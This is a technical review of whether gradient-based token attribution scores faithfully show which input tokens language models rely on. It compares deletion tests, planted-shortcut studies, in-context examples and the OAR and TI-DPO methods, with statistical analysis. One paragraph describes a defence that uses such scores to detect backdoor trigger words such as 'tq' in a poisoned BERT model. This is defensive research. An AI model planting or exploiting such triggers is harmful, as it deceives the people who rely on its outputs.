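$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04. The original test keeps 1.5 tokens on average for the first method and about 1.0 for the second, although both rank the tokens in the same order. With $\pi=0.5$, the correction uses $\alpha=1$ for the first method and $\alpha=0.5$ for the second. The two methods then have the same scores and get the same result.

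Huang and Chan vary $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The correction equalises the expected number of words but not the kind of damage done to the input. The test still sets embeddings to zero, so the problem of strange inputs remains.

#### Results under the corrected tests

Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three classification and two text-generation datasets. One of the methods, their own Grad-ELLM, uses the gradient of the next-token logit to weight the channels of the model's attention layers, then scores each input token by its contribution to those channels.

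Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models, although it led the next method by only 0.003 on one of them. No method dominated under π-Soft-NS, where Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine on both models. Huang and Chan chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses by checking which setting did best on each model and dataset, which may have given it an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

Most methods did better than random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know why. The tasks may need a lot of context, or the methods may rank the most important tokens in the wrong order.

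### Gradient norms against random rankings

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest test of a plain gradient norm on recent language models. They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is hard to guess without the full passage. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks with English translations, and the model has to predict the last English word.

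For each passage, they replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. They then repeated the experiment using padding tokens instead of zeros. Padding tokens normally fill unused space in a batch of texts. One of their scores, Semantic Scope, is the L2 norm of the gradient of the correct word's logit. The table shows the average effect of removing the tokens with the largest gradient norms, divided by the effect of removing random tokens, so 1 means no better than random.

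| Model | LAMBADA, zeros | LAMBADA, padding | Translation, zeros | Translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.8 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.6 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.1 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

Gradient norms beat random rankings in every case, and by a factor of 3 to 6 when tokens were replaced with zeros. But for the smaller Gemma model, most of that advantage disappeared when padding tokens were used instead. The model, passages and scores were the same, so the difference comes from the removal method. Basu and Chakraborty's results also depended on the removal method, reversing between deleting words and filling the gaps.

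The differences between gradient methods are much smaller. Liu and colleagues' scores did better than older gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons, by about 3% to 12% of the older method's result. Integrated gradients did better on the larger Gemma model's translations, and the remaining comparison was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues picked the best of their own scores and the best older method from the same results that they then tested, so the size of these margins is somewhat uncertain.

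Two of their scores, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope, don't use the correct word at all, yet they often did better than scores that do. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones that likely predictions depend on most. Alternatively, zeroing some tokens may disrupt the model so badly that almost any prediction would suffer. Measuring the fall for several unrelated words at the same position would help distinguish these explanations.

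#### Tests with smaller or no gains

Gradients do less well on classification tests. Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, measuring how often the predicted label changed as they removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time. The table gives the results for plain gradients on Llama 3.1 8B. Higher numbers are better for deletion, and lower numbers are better for insertion.

| Dataset | Deletion, gradient | Deletion, random | Insertion, gradient | Insertion, random |
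|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.172 |
| SST2 (review sentences) | 0.274 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.296 | 0.229 | 0.100 | 0.209 |

Gradients did slightly worse than random at deletion on both review datasets, but better than random at insertion on all three datasets. Random deletion can do well by, for example, removing "never" from "never boring", which leaves a word that points to the opposite label.

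The corrected soft tests also gave mixed results. Under π-Soft-NS, plain gradients averaged 0.500 on one of the two models and 0.467 on the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. Under π-Soft-NC, plain gradients were above random on the first model (0.878 vs. 0.779) and slightly below it on the second (0.490 vs. 0.499). On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the π-Soft-NC for plain gradients was 0.385, barely above random at 0.377, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were below random.

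The difficulty arises partly because a transformer redirects its attention when tokens disappear. Huang and Chan repeated the soft tests on the two smaller models with the attention patterns frozen to those from the original text. Plain gradients then beat random scores on average in both tests and on both models. This suggests that gradients track what tokens contribute under the original attention pattern better than they predict how the model will adapt.

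Results were similarly split in DeYoung and colleagues' original experiments, which used much older models. Simple gradients did better than random scores on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but on sufficiency in only four.

The gap is much larger for long documents. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how many questions three models still answered correctly. With 90% of the tokens removed, accuracy was 35% to 41% using gradient norms and 4% to 5% using a baseline that scores every token equally. With 95% removed, accuracy was about 10% using gradient norms and 40% to 51% using Zhang and colleagues' own method, which learns how much extra attention each token needs. Most of a long document is irrelevant to any one question, so many tokens can be removed safely even with a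 rough ranking. Because this test measures correct answers rather than the probability of the model's original output, it is better evidence that the scores are useful for shortening prompts than that they explain a particular answer.

### Comparing gradients with other methods

Shilpika and colleagues compared their probability-based score with five others on six small language models and seven prompts. Two of the five use gradients: gradient times input, and a version of SHAP that averages gradients between a baseline and the real input. The other three change the input and rerun the model. Occlusion masks one token at a time, LIME fits a simple model to the results of many random changes, and ReAgent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives.

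They held each response fixed and used four measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a normalised version of the area over the deletion curve, and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change. If two removed tokens have scores of 0.3 and 0.2, the predicted fall is 0.5, and an actual fall of 0.4 adds 0.01 to the sum that is averaged. Because infidelity depends on the scale of the scores, it suits methods whose scores estimate a change in the output, but it would be an unfair test of a gradient norm, which is not in units of output change.

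Shilpika and colleagues report that their score was better than or close to the others in most cases. Computing it is slow because it considers every token in the vocabulary at each prompt position. The comparison is also small and has no random ranking, so it can show only how the gradient methods did relative to the alternatives, not whether they found important tokens.

The test may also favour scores based on the same kind of change that it makes to the input, an advantage HETA had in tests that mask tokens. Shilpika and colleagues tested scores by replacing tokens, which resembles how their own score and ReAgent work. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests its scores by replacing embeddings with zeros, as Liu and colleagues do, so results from these papers are not directly comparable with those of Shilpika and colleagues.

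### What a good average establishes

If a ranking beats a random ranking on average, the model relied on the high-scoring tokens more than on randomly chosen ones, for that output and under that kind of removal. This holds even when the incomplete texts are strange, because the output did change when the tokens were removed. The result is more useful when the removal resembles a change that someone cares about. A developer who wants to shorten prompts by deleting words can learn a lot from a deletion test, but someone who wants to know whether the answer would differ if "12" had been "13" learns little from replacing "12" with zeros.

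The restriction to one output matters just as much for TI-DPO. Its scores use the gradient norm of a single next-token logit, which makes them closely related to Semantic Scope. Liu and colleagues' results therefore give some reason to expect them to beat random rankings. A direct test would remove the high-scoring words from the response about headaches and measure how the prediction immediately after "self-medicating" changes. Even a large change would not show that those words made people prefer the response.

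## Testing scores where the important tokens are known

A deletion test can show that a ranking beats random ones, but not which tokens should rank highest. To learn that, researchers need a list of tokens that they know the model relies on. They can get one by planting a token in the training data and teaching the model to use it, or by replacing tokens in a model's reasoning and seeing which replacements change the final answer.

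### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up tokens in three datasets: short sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews (IMDb) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied real examples, inserted the tokens at random places and set each label by a rule. This made the datasets 20% larger. They tried three rules:

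- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if a third special token also appears.
- **Ordered pair:** "#0" and "#1" both appear, and the one that comes first decides the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules, using test texts whose labels could be predicted only from the planted tokens. Models trained on the original data got 50% of these right, the same as guessing. Models trained on the altered data got at least 99.7% right, so they must have used the planted tokens.

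Bastings and colleagues graded each method by its precision, the share of its $k$ highest-scoring tokens that belong to the rule. They set $k$ to one for the single-token rule and two for the others. The table averages their results over the three datasets. The integrated gradients results use the baseline that worked best overall for each model.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
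|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half the tokens in the two-token rules. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. As in Madsen and colleagues' tests, success on one model did not carry over to another, and passing a test with a single-token rule is weak evidence that a method will work on two-token rules.

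How each token's gradient vector was reduced to a single score also mattered. L1 and L2 norms did equally well on BERT, but averaging the gradient's entries lowered the precision to about 0.42, since positive and negative entries can cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used averages, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time.

These results are encouraging for TI-DPO, which also uses an L1 norm, but the test doesn't cover one of TI-DPO's weaknesses. In a language model, the gradient of the largest logit can change without any change in the predictions, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed. The classifiers in this test, however, have a single output, so switching from the logit to the probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor and doesn't change how the norms rank the tokens.

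The planted tokens were also new to the vocabulary, so a method might rank them first because they are unusual rather than because the model uses them. Scoring the same texts with the model trained on the original data, which did not learn to use them, would test this. If the planted tokens still ranked first, the high precision would be much weaker evidence that the method finds the tokens a model relies on.

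The same doubt applies when such scores are used to find backdoors, which are trigger words that an attacker has trained a model to respond to. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a defence that combines gradients with attention. In a poisoned BERT model, the defence gave meaningless triggers such as "tq" and "mn" much higher scores than ordinary words. Because the score combines two signals, this result doesn't show how well gradients would do alone.

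#### Ordinary names as shortcuts

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted real actors' names in the training reviews, one only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Planting names in 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to create a strong shortcut. When the researchers put the name from the negative reviews into positive ones, accuracy on those reviews fell from 84% to 54%.

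They then compared the scores that each method gave to the bad actor's name and to a random name in the same reviews. This addresses the problem of unusual tokens, since both are ordinary names and only one is a shortcut. Integrated gradients separated the two names less well than either LIME or Eshuijs and colleagues' own method, which traces the output of individual attention heads back to the input tokens. They designed that method after studying how GPT-2 processed these shortcuts, which gave it an advantage. They did not test gradient norms.

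When a shortcut is weaker, it is less certain which tokens should score high. GPT-2 still correctly classified more than half of the positive reviews that contained the bad actor's name. In some of those reviews, the name may have had little effect, in which case a low score for it would be correct.

### A decisive example in the prompt

Language models can also learn a rule from examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to test attribution methods on larger models, with prompts where the most important example is known. In one task, the prompt contains examples such as "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh", which fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". A single example, "vvv → vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The paper tests whether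 an attribution method gives that example the highest score.

Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, after fine-tuning them to solve the tasks. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly. They scored each example by adding up the scores of its tokens. Because norms are never negative, a long example could get the highest score just by having more tokens, but using each example's highest token score instead gave the same overall pattern.

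Erasing one example at a time generally worked best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm tended to do best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. On several tasks every method did poorly, and even erasure was rarely perfect at finding the decisive example.

Part of that failure comes from the answer key. Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example and found that Gemma 2 2B usually fell back on a default rule. In one task, the model had to choose a letter either by its position or because it was the odd one out. Without the example, it answered 98% of questions correctly when position was the right rule and 0.5% when it was not. So the model hardly needed the example in the roughly half of questions where the default rule was correct. Erasure ranked the example first in 56% of questions on this task, and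 in 50% on two others with a similarly strong default. Those figures are close to what a faithful method should get, because a method that always picked the example would match the answer key better but describe the model less accurately.

The key is even less reliable when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Ye and colleagues tested this on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with the letter-adding task, scoring only the final answer. Gradient norms put the decisive example in the top two for 37.6% of questions, compared with 17.4% for erasure and about 20% for guessing. But erasure gave 82% of its total score to the model's own reasoning. That may well be correct, because once the reasoning contains the result, the final answer can depend on that reasoning instead of the example.

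Datta, Wang and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about integrated gradients in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (ICLR workshop poster, 2025). They report that the scores reliably capture how much individual examples influence a model's predictions. Later examples generally scored higher, which matches findings from methods that don't use gradients.

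The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Ye and colleagues test whether a method finds the one example that settles the rule, but many examples can each influence a prediction a little. Two methods can also both favour later examples on average and still disagree about which example mattered in a particular prompt. Ye and colleagues placed the decisive example at random (though never first), so a general preference for late examples would not help a method find it.

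### Tokens that flip the final answer

A planted key covers only the behaviour that the researchers planted. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a key from a model's own solutions to maths problems. They used it to test a training method called OAR. Standard GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit for a right or wrong answer. OAR gives more credit to tokens that affect the final answer, and measures that effect in two ways.

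OAR-P masks tokens. It takes a finished solution, replaces token $t$ with a padding token and measures how far the probabilities for the final answer shift:

$$I_t^{\text{P}}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,P^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $P$ is the model's distribution over the answer tokens given the original solution, and $P^{(t)}$ is the same distribution after the replacement. A solution of 500 tokens needs 500 extra runs.

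OAR-G approximates this with one backward pass. It adds a little random noise $\epsilon$ to the embeddings of all the tokens, measures the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without the noise, and takes gradient times input:

$$J=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,P_\epsilon\big),\qquad I_t^{\text{G}}=\big|\nabla_{e_t}J\cdot e_t\big|$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. Without the noise, the two distributions would be identical and every gradient would be zero, the same problem that Liu and colleagues solved by using curvature.

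But the noise makes the scores partly random. When the noise is small, the gradient is approximately the curvature of the divergence multiplied by the noise. The product $\nabla_{e_t}J\cdot e_t$ then follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and its spread indicates how sensitive the answer is to token $t$. With a single draw of the noise, the standard deviation of the score is about 76% of its mean. Averaging 16 draws would reduce that to 19%, but would require 16 backward passes.

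#### The answer key

Li and colleagues started with a correct solution, replaced one token with the model's second choice at that point, and let the model finish the solution from there. If the new answer was wrong, they counted the original token as pivotal. They did this for every token in 500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

They then ranked the tokens by each method and measured recall, the share of pivotal tokens in the top $K$ percent. OAR-P had the highest recall, followed by OAR-G. Both did better than entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty when it generated the token. So a gradient score can identify some of the same tokens as a test that takes much more compute, in a recent language model and on text that the model generated.

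Recall doesn't show how many of the selected tokens are wrong, though. If a share $q$ of all tokens are pivotal and a method selects a share $K$ of them, then

$$\text{precision}=\text{recall}\times\frac{q}{K}$$

Suppose that 10 of 200 tokens are pivotal and a method's top 40 include 8 of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 20%, because the other 32 tokens are not pivotal. Random selection would have a precision of 5%. The method would be useful for deciding which tokens to test, but a reader who assumed that all 40 were pivotal would be wrong about four-fifths of them.

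Entropy may also be an easy baseline to beat. Where entropy is high, swapping the model's top two tokens often changes nothing because they are interchangeable, such as "so" and "thus". The second token is more likely to be a mistake where entropy is very low, as with a digit in a calculation. The test therefore probably marks many low-entropy tokens as pivotal, and a ranking that puts high-entropy tokens first will miss them. Ranking the lowest-entropy tokens first, or all the digits, would be a stronger baseline.

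#### Masking a finished solution

OAR-P and the answer key also measure different things. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the solution to a problem about cookies ends with "x / 8 = 8", then "x = 8 * 8" and "x = 64". If the model had written 6 after the first equals sign, it would probably have continued to 48, so the key would count that 8 as pivotal. But masking the same 8 in the finished solution leaves "x = 64" in place, and the model can copy its answer from there, so OAR-P could give the 8 a score close to zero.

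Both results would be correct. The final answer doesn't rely on the 8 if the rest of the text stays fixed, but it does if the model rewrites everything that follows. A method that perfectly scores reliance with the text fixed would therefore miss some tokens in a key that allows for rewriting. For training, the case with rewriting is usually more relevant, because changing how a model chooses a token also changes what comes after it.

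The key covers only correct solutions, but GRPO also learns from wrong ones, so the test doesn't show whether the scores find the tokens that caused a failure. Lin and colleagues identified critical tokens in wrong solutions. Their method is slow, so they also developed a faster way to estimate which tokens are critical in large datasets, and used those estimates to train models with DPO.

The key is also limited because it tries only one replacement per token. If the second choice leads to the right answer, the token counts as harmless, even if the third would have led to a wrong one. The key also counts a token as pivotal when the second choice fails, even if several other words would have worked. The definition in *Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, which inspired this key, is stricter because it requires every likely alternative to fail.

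#### Which outcome to measure

Li and colleagues compared three targets for OAR-P. Averaging the logits over the positions that predict the answer gave the highest recall, followed by the next-token logits at the end of the text and then the log-probability of the answer. They argue that a single probability can miss large shifts among the alternatives.

This matters for TI-DPO, whose target is also at the end of the response but includes only the largest logit, not the whole distribution that gave OAR-P its second-best result. TI-DPO also trains on responses such as advice about headaches, which have no marked final answer to average over.

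#### Training results

Li and colleagues trained three Qwen models with each kind of weight. The table shows average scores on maths benchmarks. For the two larger models, the average combines success on a single attempt with the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (standard GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
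| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

The order matches the order of recall on all three models, which suggests that finding pivotal tokens helps training. OAR-G keeps most of the gain, and its training steps take only 1.4 times as long as standard GRPO's, compared with 4.2 times for OAR-P.

But the table compares weighting rules as well as scores. OAR cuts the credit of tokens below a threshold, raises it for tokens above the threshold, and then rescales the weights so that they average 1. The random and entropy versions have their own rules. Li and colleagues varied the threshold for OAR-G on Qwen2.5-7B and found that accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, ranged from 61.3% to 78.1%, compared with 75.8% for standard GRPO. The same kind of gradient score could therefore improve accuracy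 or seriously reduce it, depending on the threshold. Applying OAR's rule to entropy would give a fairer comparison.

A method called KTAE also came close on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an average of 59.0. It favours tokens statistically associated with correct answers and doesn't measure the model's reliance on them. This is another reason not to treat a training gain as evidence of faithfulness.

### Measured effects for every token

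The keys so far divide tokens into important and unimportant ones. Oh and Schuler compared gradient norms with a number for every token, using OPT-125M, a small language model. They split the model's final logits $\mathbf z$ into one contribution per input token, plus a remainder $\mathbf b$ that belongs to no token:

$$\mathbf z=\sum_k \mathbf z'_k+\mathbf b$$

To measure the effect of token $k$, they subtracted its contribution, recomputed the probabilities and recorded how far the log-probability of the next word fell:

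$$\Delta\text{LP}_k=\log_2 p(w)-\log_2 p_{\setminus k}(w)$$

They did this for news articles and other texts, and the larger of the two collections gave about 163 million pairs of tokens and predictions. The gradient norms correlated only weakly with these effects (by Pearson correlation), though more strongly than attention weights did.

$\Delta\text{LP}$ is itself an attribution score, so comparing gradient scores with it does not test them against known correct answers. The contributions add up exactly, but subtracting a token's contribution is not the same as deleting the token. The calculation keeps the attention pattern from the full text, which could change if the token were deleted. A gradient includes the effect of small changes in attention, so the two measures could disagree even if each were correct about its own kind of change.

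Pooling all the predictions probably weakened the correlation too, because when a model is confident, its log-probability gradients are small even for important tokens. Gradient norms could rank the tokens well within each prediction and still correlate poorly across millions of predictions. Computing a separate rank correlation for each prediction would remove this problem.

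## Comparing scores with correct answers, question by question

Yang and colleagues checked TI-DPO's weights by comparing them with whether the model answered questions correctly, rather than by removing or replacing tokens. For each of six benchmarks, they drew 100 test questions at random and used the trained model's gradients to calculate a weight for every token. They averaged the five largest weights for each question and scored the model's answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the 100 averages and the 100 scores. This is a sample-level correlation, because each data point is one question from a single task.

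| Task | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code) | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| GSM8K | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| IFEval | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.44 |
| GPQA | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.36 |

The paper gives no intervals. Those in the table come from a standard approximation explained below.

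Yang and colleagues conclude that the link between token importance and correct answers is strongest in code generation and relatively weak in MMLU, which covers many disciplines. They consider the low values reasonable because token importance is only one factor in whether an answer is right. They also point to noise from varied prompts, uneven difficulty and the randomness of token gradients. They don't specify which of their three trained models answered the questions, or whether the scored text was the question, the model's answer or the reference answer.

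### From a correlation to a gap between two groups

When one of the two quantities is always 0 or 1, the Pearson correlation has a simple form. Let $x$ be a question's top-five mean and $y$ its 1 or 0. Let $p$ be the share of right answers, $m_1$ and $m_0$ the average of $x$ over right and wrong answers, and $s$ the standard deviation of $x$ over all the questions. Wrong answers add nothing to the average of $xy$, which is therefore $p\,m_1$. The covariance is

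$$p\,m_1-p\,\big[p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0\big]=p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$$

The standard deviation of $y$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

$$r=\frac{m_1-m_0}{s}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If half the answers are right, the square root is 0.5, so right answers score 0.36 standard deviations higher on average when the correlation is 0.18, and 0.70 higher when it is 0.35. If the scores in each group are also normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time at a correlation of 0.18 and 70% at 0.35, compared with 50% by chance.

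In the formula, the correlation also depends on how often the model is right. The smallest TI-DPO model answers 81% of GSM8K questions and 68% of HumanEval questions correctly. If the correlations came from that model, the gap between right and wrong answers would be nearly the same on both tasks, at 0.74 standard deviations on GSM8K and 0.75 on HumanEval. The correlations of 0.29 and 0.35 would then differ almost entirely because the model makes fewer mistakes on GSM8K.

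Sampling error blurs the comparison further. The intervals in the table use Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ into a number with roughly normal errors:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For MMLU, $z$ is 0.18, and with $n=100$ the interval extends 0.20 on either side. Converting the ends back gives −0.02 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with no correlation at all. (The method assumes that both quantities are normal, so it is only approximate for a yes/no outcome.)

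HumanEval and MMLU differ by 0.18 in $z$, with a standard error of 0.14. If the two true correlations were equal, samples of this size would produce a gap at least this large about 20% of the time. The chance is higher when the two tasks are the highest and lowest of six. The six correlations vary less than one would expect from sampling error alone. Together they suggest a single modest correlation of about 0.27, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.34. They give no good reason to think that token importance matters more for code than for MMLU.

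### Shuffling the weights

A correlation of 0.27 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't show whether the weights pick out the right tokens. Suppose the five largest weights in the word problem about Mia's apples are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.8 whether they belong to "12", "5", "gives", "away" and "apples" or to "Mia", "has", "and", "how" and the full stop.

Shuffling the weights within every question in this way changes none of the 100 top-five means, so the correlation stays the same. Even reversing the order, so that the token the model relied on most gets the smallest weight, would not change it. A perfectly faithful set of weights and a completely misleading one can therefore have the same correlation with correct answers.

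The top-five mean measures different things depending on how the method rescales its scores. Min–max rescaling sets the highest weight to 1, so the mean depends on how close the next four weights are to 1. Dividing by the sum has a different effect, as two invented ten-token texts show.

| | One token stands out | Nine tokens are close |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 10, eight scores of 1, and 0 | 10, eight scores of 9, and 0 |
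| Top-five mean after min–max rescaling | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Top-five mean after dividing by the sum | 0.16 | 0.11 |

If the scores were min–max rescaled, a positive correlation would mostly mean that the model is right more often when several tokens score about as high as the top one. If they were divided by their sum, it could mean that the model is right more often when a few tokens score much higher than the rest. The reported weights don't fit the third version's formula, so it is unclear which pattern the correlations describe.

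A better check would use a quantity that depends on which tokens receive which weights. For maths problems, researchers could add up the weight on the numbers in each problem, correlate that total with correctness, and repeat the calculation with shuffled weights. If the correlation stayed the same after shuffling, the choice of tokens would have contributed nothing to it.

### Relying on the right words and getting the right answer

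Even that check would compare the weights with correctness rather than reliance, because a model can use the relevant words and still answer incorrectly, or answer correctly without using them.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Relied on the relevant words** | Completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", and would name another city for another country | Adds Mia's 12 and 5 and answers 17, and would answer 18 if "12" were "13" |
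| **Ignored a relevant word** | Answers "very" when asked how symmetrical some bricks are, and also when asked how spherical they are | Completes "Tsar Peter I was born in" with 1984 and a degree from a Croatian university |

The bricks example comes from the photograph system that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested by changing words. The Berlin and Tsar Peter completions come from Falcon-7B, an open language model. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2023) uses them to show that false answers can be as fluent as true ones. Nobody changed the words in those two prompts to confirm what the model relied on, but a model that made full use of "Tsar" seems unlikely to produce 1984.

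A faithful score should be high for the relevant words whenever the model relies on them, whether its answer is right or wrong. The score's correlation with correctness depends on how many questions the model gets right and wrong when it relies on those words and when it doesn't. Suppose a model relies on the relevant words in 80 of 100 questions, and gets 40 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20 right. Half the answers are right in both groups, so even a perfect measure of reliance would have zero correlation with correctness. This is a good reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to use the correct answers when testing faithfulness.

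Some mistakes do come from neglecting part of the prompt. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces why models preferred a wrong token to an alternative on four benchmarks. In one category of failure, the model gave too little weight to critical input tokens. On three of the benchmarks, including IFEval, the heat map over the input alone showed a sign of the failure in most cases. Errors in numerical reasoning often required a finer analysis inside the model. A model that adds when it should subtract may use all the right tokens, and its input heat map would then look much the same as for a correct answer.

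### Difficulty, length and confidence

A correlation between weights and correctness could also come from a third quantity that affects both. Difficulty could be that quantity, since easy questions may have short, plain wording that produces a particular pattern of gradients. If the top-five mean and correctness each had a correlation of 0.52 with how easy a question is, and no other connection, their correlation with each other would be 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27, which is the average across TI-DPO's six tasks.

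Text length directly affects the weights. If every token has the same score, dividing by the sum gives each one a weight of 0.02 in a text of 50 tokens and 0.005 in a text of 200. A model that makes more mistakes on problems with long solutions would therefore have lower weights on its wrong answers, whichever tokens it used. Min–max rescaling tends to have the opposite effect, because a longer text has more tokens that could come close to the top score.

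The model's confidence is harder to separate from the gradient. Confident answers are right more often, and the $1-p$ factor can carry that confidence into the scores when a method averages log-probability gradients over many positions, as TI-DPO's first version does. The scores could therefore predict correctness because they partly repeat information already in the output probabilities. Yang and colleagues don't report how well those probabilities alone would have predicted whether the same answers were correct. They could check this by predicting correctness from length and confidence, then testing whether adding the weights improves the prediction.

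#### When the target contains the answer

The problem is much worse if the target uses the reference answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", the reference is "yes", and a researcher scores tokens with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of "yes". The model answers "yes" when $p$ is above 0.5, so the factor is below 0.5 exactly when the model is right. The factor alone therefore separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, because it was calculated using the reference answer. The gradient's length also depends on other things, so it would predict correctness less than perfectly, but much of its success would still come from using the reference answer.

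TI-DPO's third version takes the gradient of the largest logit, which can be computed without a reference answer. But if Yang and colleagues applied this method to the text of the reference answer, the weights could still reflect how closely that text matches what the model would have written. Scoring only the question or the model's own answer would avoid this problem.

### Predicting errors from attributions

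Other researchers set out to predict errors from attribution scores. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) trains a second model to judge whether an answer is right, using features of the input and its attribution scores, and compares it with versions trained without the scores. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) tries to detect invented words in translations, based on the idea that a sound translation of a word should depend on a few source words. Its attribution scores should therefore have low entropy, meaning that they are concentrated rather than spread evenly. The resulting classifier often wrongly flagged common words such as "at" and "the".

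Snyder and colleagues tested the same idea on factual questions. They expected a model to focus on a few tokens when it can answer correctly and on many when it can't. They gave six open models, with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters, trivia questions and questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. They computed integrated gradients for the first token of each response, then trained a small neural network to predict from these scores whether the answer would be wrong. They trained similar classifiers on the output probabilities and on two kinds of internal signal at the same position.

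They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Input to the classifier | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.72 |
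| Attention | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Activations in the last layer | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Output probabilities did better than integrated gradients in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, and the attribution scores were often no better than guessing. The entropy of the attribution scores did not follow the expected pattern either. For wrong answers, the scores were slightly more spread out on the trivia questions but on average more concentrated on the other three topics.

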